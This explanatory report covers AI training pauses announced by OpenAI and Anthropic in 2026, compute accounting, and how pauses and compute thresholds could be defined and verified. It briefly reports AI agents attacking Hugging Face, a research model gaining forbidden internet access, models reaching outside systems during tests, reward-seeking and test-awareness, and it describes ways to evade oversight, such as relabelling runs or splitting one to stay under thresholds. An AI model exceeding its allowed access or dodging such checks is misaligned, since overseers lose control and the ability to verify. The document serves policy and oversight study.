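# Preparatory work during AI training pauses, and how a pause can be defined and verified

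## What happens before a frontier training run, and what a pause interrupts

A training pause is a commitment not to carry out a stated kind of AI training until a set date or until some condition is met. In 2026, companies that build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, began to announce such pauses for their own work. Training adjusts a model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. A training run is one continuous or linked process of adjusting those weights. A frontier training run follows a long period of construction, purchasing, testing and experiments, and most of this preparatory work can continue while training is paused.

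A developer might announce that it has paused training while its contractors finish a new data centre and its engineers run the new chips at full load to find the faulty ones. Whether this counts as a pause depends on what each step contributes to the finished model and on what the promise to pause was for. Read literally, the promise covers only training, and nobody is training the next model. But if the next run needs the new data centre and could not have begun before it was ready, the pause has not delayed the developer. An outsider who saw only the electricity bill could hardly tell the chip tests from training.

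### The path from site to release

A developer, or a cloud company that rents capacity to it, first has to find land, secure electricity and put up the building. Larger projects take longer. The best guess in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, which is roughly the time between deciding to build and having the machines in use.

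The chips also arrive over a long period. The chip maker Nvidia has announced Rubin Ultra NVL576, a system that joins hundreds of processors into one machine, for 2027. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, predicts that probably only a fraction of the eventual build-out will happen in 2028 and most of it in 2029. If this one commentator's forecast is right, a pause of a few weeks is short compared with the preparation for the run it postpones.

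Technicians then install the machines, connect them by a fast network and begin burn-in, a period of heavy load that makes weak parts fail before anyone depends on them. The chips in a large run work in step, so one fault can hold up all the others. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI on one of its open models, describes a stage that needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Engineers may well use a stretch of actual training as a realistic burn-in load. This adjusts the weights of a throwaway model and contributes nothing to the next frontier model unless somebody keeps the result.

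Data preparation can go on at the same time. It once meant mainly collecting and filtering text, but it now also takes a good deal of computing. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the development of six open models, the largest with about 375 billion weights. About 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the text the institute prepared for pretraining were synthetic, produced by its own data pipelines.

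Developers settle most of a model's design through small experiments before the large run starts. The K2 team made its main decisions this way because pretraining takes most of the compute. It fitted a rule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) across models of several sizes, and it chose its data mixture by predicting how a full-sized model would score on benchmarks. Such predictions can be good. Four K2 models that differ in size by nearly a factor of ten followed almost the same curve of improvement once the team put their results on a common scale. A developer that continues such experiments during a pause is therefore effectively working on the next model, although that model's weights do not yet exist.

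Pretraining creates the model's weights. It is the first and usually longest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The largest K2 model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion more in a continuation that the team calls mid-training, which used better selected data and longer documents. Next comes post-training, mainly reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a checking program scores the results, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards whatever succeeded. The K2 team used RL to train five separate specialists, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It merged their weights into one model in a few minutes and finished with further training on worked examples.

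The last steps are evaluation and release. Tests don't change the weights, though the K2 team ran them throughout and used the findings to shape later stages. Pretraining and post-training are the steps that change the future model's weights. The merging step is unusual because it changes every weight but takes almost no computing.

### What stops when pretraining stops

Each stage starts from the checkpoint (the saved weights) that the previous stage produced. A developer that pauses pretraining stops making new base models but can still post-train its latest one again. Post-training can be quick. For the largest K2 model, it took 13.3 days, including 4.7 days of RL. The Allen Institute for AI needed about 56 days from the start of training to a finished model, with about 47 days for pretraining and its continuations and about 9 for post-training, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips.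 Both examples come from smaller, open projects, and the proportions may well be different at the frontier, where companies rarely publish such schedules.

People disagree about how much a halt to pretraining matters. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, holds that pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities and that later stages mostly draw them out. In an essay of 22 November 2026, he described building a large computer, pretraining a model on it, and then eliciting the model's abilities with fine-tuning, RL and other techniques. He granted that progress in algorithms can blur the line between the phases. His evidence was a graph of OpenAI's perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics.

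The commentator thezvi read the same graph differently in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, arguing that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must therefore have come from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found that recent gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. The two readings of the graph are compatible if they apply to different years. On thezvi's account, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so halting it would have slowed OpenAI little in 2024 but would slow it a good deal more in late 2026. Even then, productive work on post-training and reasoning could continue.

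### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the amount of calculation that a task uses. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. (People also use the word for the chips themselves.) One way to estimate the compute of a run starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

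Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak that the chips reach. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a model that cost about €500,000 to train, uses a peak of 312 trillion operations per second for each Nvidia A100 chip. Post-training used about 4,000 chip-hours, which at full speed would come to 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The report gives 3.6 × 10²⁰, so the chips ran at about 8% of their peak. Pretraining took roughly 235,000 chip-hours, or about 10²³ FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 40%. Post-training thus accounted for 1.6% of the chip-hours but, on this assumption, only about 0.3% of the computation. A limit written in FLOP would therefore count post-training as a much smaller share of the work than a limit written in chip-hours would. This matters for any compute threshold, which is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies.

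A second estimate of pretraining compute uses a common rule of thumb: six operations per token for each weight active for that token. For the largest K2 model, with 23.6 billion active weights and 15.1 trillion training tokens, this gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly twenty times the figure for EngGPT2. The two estimates rest on different records, so an auditor who has both can check one against the other.

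Frontier developers work with far more hardware. In 2025, Epoch AI valued OpenAI's stock of compute at over $15 billion, growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. If that trend continued, the stock would pass $30 billion in 2026, and a trillion-dollar cluster would follow around 2030, or around 2035 once Epoch AI allows for longer lead times. The compute used in the largest training runs may grow faster, by a factor of about five a year (doubling roughly every five months), because newer chips do more computation per dollar and a developer can give a single run a larger share of its machines.

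### Who has to be convinced

The simplest pause is one that a company decides on by itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this when it postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. It didn't need anyone else's agreement, and no outsider had a right to verify the pause. Such a company may want to convince its staff, investors, customers and the officials deciding whether to regulate it that the pause is real. They can doubt the claim, but most of them lose little immediately if it is false.

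Rivals stand to lose more, because each company in a joint scheme gives up progress on the understanding that the others will too, and a member that cheats gains on those that comply. Pachocki proposed such a scheme, in which developers would not cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached an agreed milestone. Google, Anthropic, Meta and others would have to accept the same measurements, as International Business Times noted in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The proposal left open who would verify the measurements.

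That gap is serious, because a company can game the measure. In a deliberately silly example from *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but may still be extremely capable. Catching subtler tricks would require competent auditors with access to the training code and data, and a third party to settle disputes. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still supported the proposal as a start. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed that companies disclose how they divide their compute among serving customers, research on new capabilities and other uses, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. If a law imposed either scheme, companies would also have to satisfy a government agency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for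 legislation along such lines. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) supported slowing development but called a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

In an agreement between states, the party that needs convincing is a foreign government that may regard the other side as an adversary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) takes the United States and China as its main case. It defines verification as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. It assumes that a state with ample resources might try to cheat, so a government's own report could only be a starting point. Inspectors would have to visit data centres and count the chips. Operators would keep a record of every job and show that too few chip-hours remained unexplained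 for a forbidden run.

Whether slowing down requires such an agreement depends largely on how long the slowdown has to last. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could no longer learn from American models and methods. It therefore argued that the United States could regulate alone and probably keep its lead. The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary, which is longer than either lead would last. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) concluded that international coordination is probably unavoidable.

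### Three questions about any pause

People who argue about pauses often conflate three questions: whether the developer kept the literal terms of its promise, whether the pause slowed anything, and whether anyone outside the developer can tell.

A developer that has promised to hold back pretraining can run RL training every day, changing the weights of its best model, without breaking the letter of that promise. Public summaries easily lose the distinction between pretraining and training in general. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) uses the word "training", but Anthropic's commitment covered pretraining.

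Whether a pause slowed anything depends on what would have happened without it. If the developer in the opening example could not have used its new data centre before March, a pause that ends in March has delayed nothing. If the centre was ready in January, the run starts two months late, though experiments in the meantime may recover part of the loss by making the run more efficient. A pause can therefore delay capabilities by much less than its own length. Lifland used a model to estimate that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, with research continuing, would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He suspected that the model somewhat understated the effect, and the estimate depends on its assumptions about how research feeds into progress. A developer can also hold back a finished model while work on its successor continues, but ChinaTalk's writer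 declined to call that pacing, since capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. Unused chips, data and methods that build up during a pause, known as overhang, may also speed up the work after it.

Even a sincere developer may have little evidence of a pause to offer outsiders. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see pretraining begin. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. The Tech Trenches blogger conceded that there was some indirect evidence, because Anthropic had already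 disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement carries legal risk. He therefore accepted that the company had moved something, but he still could not check the dates.

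## What the announced pauses stopped and what they left running

The idea of pausing frontier training reached a wide public in 2023. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and a government moratorium if the developers didn't act quickly.

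The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It described this as a step back from the race towards ever larger models, not a halt to all AI work, and it encouraged research on making existing systems safer and easier to understand. But it gave no way of measuring "more powerful", so a developer could have kept improving GPT-4 with further training and argued that the result was still GPT-4.

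### OpenAI and GPT-5 in 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about what should pause. He denied a claim in an early version that OpenAI was training GPT-5: "We are not and won't for some time." He added that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the signatories had left out. In May he told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI was not training what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. He also doubted the value of a fixed period because he didn't know what developers would do when the six months ended.

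His assurances ran to the middle of November 2023, almost two months longer than the period in the letter. If they were accurate, OpenAI did roughly what the signatories wanted with its next large model, but it never agreed to pause and gave up nothing it had planned. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept working on GPT-4, and in November 2023 it announced GPT-4 Turbo, which it described as more capable. The letter's terms were too loose to settle whether the training behind GPT-4 Turbo would have broken them.

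Work on GPT-5 has several possible start dates. Altman told the Financial Times in an interview of 13 November 2023 that OpenAI was working on the model. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had begun a training run in mid-2023 that also tested a design for GPT-5. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, which it didn't name. GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

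The newspaper's report and Altman's denial can both be true. A run that tests a design is preparation for GPT-5, and during that run an executive can honestly say that GPT-5 itself is not in training. But most people who heard the denial probably concluded that OpenAI had stopped working on its next model.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI announced pauses in 2026. The one in August followed a July incident in which its agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August the company said it had stopped RL training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, as the company later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), but smaller runs continued.

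OpenAI therefore limited the pause by both purpose and size. An RL run intended purely for research was exempt from the two-week stop even if it used the same methods, and a moderately large run could go ahead while the largest one waited. Both limits depended on what the company's staff meant to do with a model and which runs they had planned, which only the company knew.

OpenAI had a good reason to keep some training going. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reported on 21 August that the large run was waiting while OpenAI studied what Altman had described to Heath as "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intend. If RL itself produces such behaviour, researchers can hardly study it without doing some RL, and a small run is cheaper and probably safer than a large one. OpenAI may also learn from the same small runs how to make the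 large one more productive. An observer could not tell from a run's size which purpose it served, and the staff involved might not think of the two as separate.

Heath also reported that, according to OpenAI, its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute under monitoring (inference is running a model after training). He pointed out that this was not 20% of all the company's internal inference, but still called it a substantial tax on compute. The monitoring would outlast the two-week pause and take up chips for as long as OpenAI kept it in place, so it could eventually slow research more than the pause did.

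### The eleven days in September

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, one of its research models gained internet access it was not supposed to have, and the company stopped the training run involved. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

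That sentence has two possible readings. "With tool-use" may apply only to inference, in which case all training of these models stopped. If it also applies to training and evaluation, pretraining could have continued, because a model doesn't use tools while it learns to predict text. News outlets generally wrote that OpenAI had paused training, without making this distinction. When the company announced the end of the pause, it said that it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" (quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), but it didn't mention pretraining. This fits the second reading somewhat better, although OpenAI may have had no pretraining run under way in September.

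According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company used the pause to tighten its security, bar internet access, and have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments so that engineers could repair the weaknesses they found. AI agents were therefore running at OpenAI even though the pause covered the use of tools. They may have run on less capable models, or the company may have treated security tests as an exception. Either would be sensible, but someone measuring activity in the data centres that week would have seen chips in use and would have needed to know about the tests to understand why.

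OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It had said it would restart only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it made that judgement itself. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all those affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times noted that the two organisations had not verified the repairs, so their review did not confirm that OpenAI had met its condition for restarting.

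The public had learned of the pause by 25 September, about five days after it began. OpenAI disclosed its end only on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. For those 22 days, twice the length of the pause itself, outsiders who relied on the company's announcements had reason to think that training was still on hold.

Some reports that the pause had ended also confused its timing. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated story, dated the triggering incident to 2 September, as did UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, which cites Channel NewsAsia. That date conflicts with OpenAI's own report, which gave 20 September, and with The Tribune's statement that training restarted 11 days after the pause began. Somebody probably dropped the zero from "20". A reader who took 2 September as the start of the pause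 would think it had lasted 29 days.

### Anthropic's pauses

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and had also halted external cyber evaluations. An RL environment is the simulated setting in which a model practises. A developer that withdraws some environments can still pretrain models and run RL in the rest. How much training this pause displaced depends on how many environments Anthropic classed as higher-risk and how heavily it had been using them.

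Less than two weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to improve the capabilities of its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He expected that progress would "still seem fast". Continuing research at a reduced pace is compatible with his aim of gaining time, as long as the delay is real.

Anthropic first made the pretraining delay public on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share offering. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model to better protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. It warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and cause it to fall behind competitors. Tech Trenches quoted the prospectus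 as saying the delay lasted "for more than a month" and noted that the disclosure appeared in the risk factors section, which ran to about 94 pages.

Five weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced in the second part of his essay that pretraining would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The blogger at Tech Trenches treats the two disclosures as the same delay, announced to two audiences. He is probably right, since a decision in October to postpone a November start by more than a month would fit both. But the reasons differ a little: Anthropic cited theft in the prospectus, while in the essay Amodei also wanted better alignment, meaning model behaviour closer to human values and intentions. The company may have first planned a shorter delay for security and then lengthened it.

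If there was only one delay, Hindustan Times was misleading when it wrote that Anthropic "paused training" for more than a month, because on 26 October the run was not yet due to begin. OpenAI had stopped a run in progress, which leaves traces such as a saved checkpoint and a sudden fall in chip activity. Anthropic delayed the start of a run, and the main evidence of that is a plan that only its own staff had seen.

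The months that Amodei gave do not fix the length of the delay either. A move from 1 November to 31 January would be 13 weeks, and a move from 30 November to 1 January would be less than five. With the promise of at least six weeks, the delay could be anywhere from six to 13 weeks. The original start date had already arrived or passed by the day of the announcement. Before the announcement, the public had heard of a delay only through the prospectus and news reports about it.

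Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. The prospectus had disclosed that four Anthropic models reached real outside systems during safety tests, but he described the delay as a step towards a higher standard. He also said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

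The announcement went further than some readers of the prospectus had expected. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi had concluded that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would slow its research only if the rest of the industry did too. In the November essay, Amodei called the new measures "voluntary and unilateral". They apply whether or not anyone else follows, but Anthropic can withdraw them whenever it chooses.

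### What continues during Anthropic's delay

The most direct statement about continuing work is in the notes to Amodei's November essay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale internal research had not stopped and would make up for some of the delay, but by no means all. The Russian magazine Profile reported the note in nearly the same terms in *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* and kept the English phrase "smaller-scale".

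Neither outlet mentions data centre construction or hardware testing in its account of the note. The exemption they report is for research, and their accounts don't show that Anthropic either expressly permitted building and testing or promised to stop them. The commitment covers pretraining of the next frontier model, so any other activity can continue without an exemption.

Other evidence suggests that computing capacity kept growing. Anthropic has agreed to rent machines with Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the terms from the prospectus. Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion over a period that extends into 2029, and the price rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. Anthropic expected that to happen in December 2026, in the middle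 of the delay, so some burn-in of the new machines probably falls in the same weeks. Anthropic may want the capacity for serving customers, and the quoted terms do not tie it to the next pretraining run. But if the deliveries arrive on time, Anthropic will have more chips in January than it had in November.

The contracts also give Anthropic a reason to keep its chips in use. Six weeks at the full SpaceXAI rate cost more than $4 billion. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic must also pay $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Delaying pretraining does not reduce these bills, so Anthropic will probably use the chips set aside for the run for other work in the meantime, such as answering customers, RL or the smaller experiments that Amodei's note allows.

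Some of the preparation is the reason for the delay. The journalist Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive frontier models, to make the weights harder to steal. It also plans to move more of its research into similar environments. A pause that forbade all work on computing infrastructure would have prevented the company from building the safeguard it said it was waiting for. But a developer can also use a finished secure cluster to start its next frontier run.

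The work on training material has the same overlap. Anthropic is strengthening its RL environments and pretraining data to improve alignment, and it assesses whether significant advances in algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. Mathur lists this work among the safety measures, and it may well make the next model safer. But in January the company will also have better data, better environments and a set of approved algorithms, some of which could make the model more capable too.

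The movement of staff is the clearest sign of a real sacrifice. By Mathur's account, dozens of technical employees had already moved from other work, mainly in RL, pretraining and inference, to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were following them. thezvi gives Anthropic's headcount as about 5,300 at the end of September, so these 100 would be about 2% of the company. They presumably make up a larger share of the teams that build new models, because many of the 5,300 do other jobs. If the staff who moved stay in their new posts after January, the effect on capability research could last longer than the delay.

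The company restricted two other activities at the same time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training, though safety and security work is exempt. Neither measure stops training, and the release pause began after Anthropic had updated its leading Fable and Mythos models, on 9 November.

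### The four pauses compared

The table lists the terms of the pauses as the companies and news outlets described them. "Continued" includes activities that a company expressly exempted and activities that the stated terms did not cover.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, RL environments | Anthropic, pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Activity stopped** | RL training of models meant for release; the largest planned RL run | Training, evaluation and inference with tools for the most capable models, with some doubt about pretraining | Higher-risk RL environments; external cyber evaluations | Pretraining of the next frontier model |
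| **Activity continued** | Smaller runs | Security tests with AI agents; possibly pretraining | Training outside those environments was still allowed | Smaller-scale research; work on secure clusters and training data; expected delivery of rented chips |
| **Start** | Between 20 July and 18 August 2026 | 20 September 2026 | Summer 2026 | Undisclosed day in November 2026 |
| **Condition for ending** | Two weeks for release-bound models; the largest run waited during a study of misalignment, until 28 August | OpenAI's own confidence in added safeguards; ended 1 October | No condition reported; lasted several weeks | Anthropic's own satisfaction with safety progress; January 2027 at the earliest |
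| **When the public learned of it** | 18 August | Start by 25 September; end on 23 October | 31 August | 26 October in the prospectus, if it is the same delay; 30 November in the essay |
| **Who outside could check** | No outside check of the pause reported | METR and Redwood had reviewed internal systems but had not verified the repairs | Possibly METR, which was inside Anthropic from 12 August | Possibly embedded evaluators |

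The entries on outside checks describe opportunities to confirm a pause, but nobody has reported using them for that. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches, and METR's published findings concerned the speed of the company's progress. The review ended before the month in which pretraining was due to start, so METR's staff might have learned of the plan but could not have watched the company keep to the delay during that visit.

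### Arguments over the exemptions

Amodei defends the delay by comparing it with the gaps between competitors. He argues that six weeks is a substantial amount to give up because the gap between American developers is usually a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. This argument is strongest if the pause delays the model by the full six weeks, but he concedes in his note that it will not, because the smaller-scale research recovers part of the time. He has not said how much, and other people's estimates are meant to measure different things.

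"Smaller-scale" is also a relative term. If the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, a run one-fifth the size of the next frontier run would match the largest of the year before. Amodei may well have meant far smaller experiments, but the phrase as reported does not exclude a run that would have been at the frontier in 2025. Employees would need a more exact rule to tell whether a proposed experiment was too large.

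The Tech Trenches blogger objects less to the research than to how little Anthropic's customers and investors had to give up. He points out that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that Amodei mentioned that much longer delay only months afterwards, in a post on X. The six-week delay came with a long essay and a legislative programme. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November, so the products that currently bring in revenue arrived on schedule. His point about the immediate cost is fair, but it has little bearing on the cost in 2027, when the postponed model would have been ready sooner without the delay.

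The stock market offers weak evidence on the same question. Heath had written in August that it was hard not to imagine a strong market reaction if a listed company made a move like OpenAI's. Anthropic was listed when it announced its delay, and its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to the Associated Press. Investors evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster. However, many of them could already have read in the prospectus about a delay, and index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. The Tech Trenches blogger, who is otherwise hostile, admitted he could not say how much of the rise came from the essay.

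His sharpest criticism is of the 14-day rule's exemption for safety research. The company decides which work counts as safety and which as capabilities, and he found no commitment in the essay to log the jobs that use a new model or to publish the log. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge the borderline cases, but that would help only if the evaluator can see the work. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have so far given embedded evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The experiments that continue during a pretraining delay are likely to contain a good deal of that intellectual property.

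## How to define the training that is paused

The companies described their 2026 pauses in ordinary language, and most of the arguments that followed were about which activities the descriptions covered. Leicht similarly complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what "pacing", or choosing how fast AI develops, means in practice. A more exact commitment could specify a single training run, a stage of training, an amount of compute, or a level of capability.

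*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets out three tests for defining which compute use a company would have to restrict. The same tests are useful for judging a definition of a pause. The restriction should slow AI progress substantially, it should still do so if companies relabel their work to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. A rule that counts everything an AI company does would pass all three tests, but Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one, so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety work and outsiders keep access to the models.

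### One run or one stage

If a company pauses a named run, such as the pretraining of its next flagship model, its engineers know exactly which job not to run. The pause is harder to verify. Inspectors can look for the run in the job records and check that there are no new checkpoints, but they also have to examine every other large run in case one is the same project under another name. If the company pauses "Model 8" but starts "Model 7.9" with a slightly different mix of data, it has technically kept its promise without delaying anything. This can happen even if the company doesn't intend to cheat, since developers often test a design in one run before using it in the next.

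A pause on all pretraining covers every new base model, whatever its name, but still allows RL. Four days after Anthropic announced its delay, its chief science officer released the company's curve of pretraining loss, which Pachocki calls perplexity, and pointed out that it doesn't depend on RL (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a Chinese news report on his post, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Most of that gain probably came after pretraining, so a pretraining pause would have done little to prevent it.

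Kaplan also warned, according to IT之家, that limiting only pretraining might push developers to use more RL, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. This warning also applies to Anthropic's own delay. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with larger pretraining runs showed less misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

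The boundary between stages is also easy to move. The K2 team, for example, used the same basic task in mid-training as in pretraining. A developer that has paused pretraining could take an old base model, train it on several trillion new tokens and call this mid-training. A safer definition would use the stage's method and size, for example next-token training on more than a stated number of tokens. Inspectors would then need to see the training code and data, because they couldn't tell what a job does from its name.

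Pausing every stage of training would cover more activity, but it would also block repairs to models already in use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats limits on training, post-training and inference as separate capacities that governments may need. It argues that if a dangerous model already exists, limiting new training is less relevant than controlling how people run the existing model. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that during its September pause it had "paused training and evaluation of our most capable models". This wording favours the broader reading of the pause, though it still doesn't mention pretraining.

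### Compute thresholds in three laws

A compute threshold applies to any sufficiently large run, whatever its name or stage. To calculate a run's compute, inspectors need either the number of chips, the hours and the utilisation, or the number of weights and training tokens. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of compute thresholds as high, meaning that no technological obstacle prevents their use. They rate capability thresholds as medium because implementing them would take significant effort. Both ratings are preliminary and concern how to define the limit, which is easier than proving that a company has kept to it.

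The European Union, California and New York already have compute thresholds in law. These laws use the thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, such as reporting, and don't ban a training run merely for crossing one. A pause that used the same thresholds would prohibit the runs that cross them.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can contest this presumption. According to the act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the total includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before deployment. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, another company that later modifies the model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the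 original model.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations closes a small loophole, since engineers can do some of the arithmetic in whole numbers. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

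New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 didn't specify whether later fine-tuning counts. It covered a smaller model made by distilling a frontier model (training on its outputs) if the compute cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so the amended text may differ on either point.

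A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP may already be too high to slow a leading developer. IT之家 reports that, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, and many used far less. A pause on training above that threshold might not have affected most of Anthropic's releases that year. The totals could be higher if Anthropic left out some of the RL or synthetic data, but IT之家 doesn't explain how the company counted. Tenobrus, a METR employee whose personal comment thezvi quotes, prefers perplexity to compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. As methods improve, a fixed compute threshold lets through more capable models every year.

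### A large run in two parts

Written as a formula, the rule of thumb for pretraining compute is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Here, "parameters" means the model's active weights. For each token, the chips do about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

Take a model with 10¹² active parameters and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens:

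6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is 20% above the American thresholds. The developer could instead save the model after 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, give it a name, and train it on the other 5 × 10¹² tokens in a new job. The two stages would use 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 0.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so neither would exceed a limit of 10²⁶ that applies to each run separately. The result can still be the same model that a single run would have produced, if the developer also saves the settings of the training procedure and continues with them.

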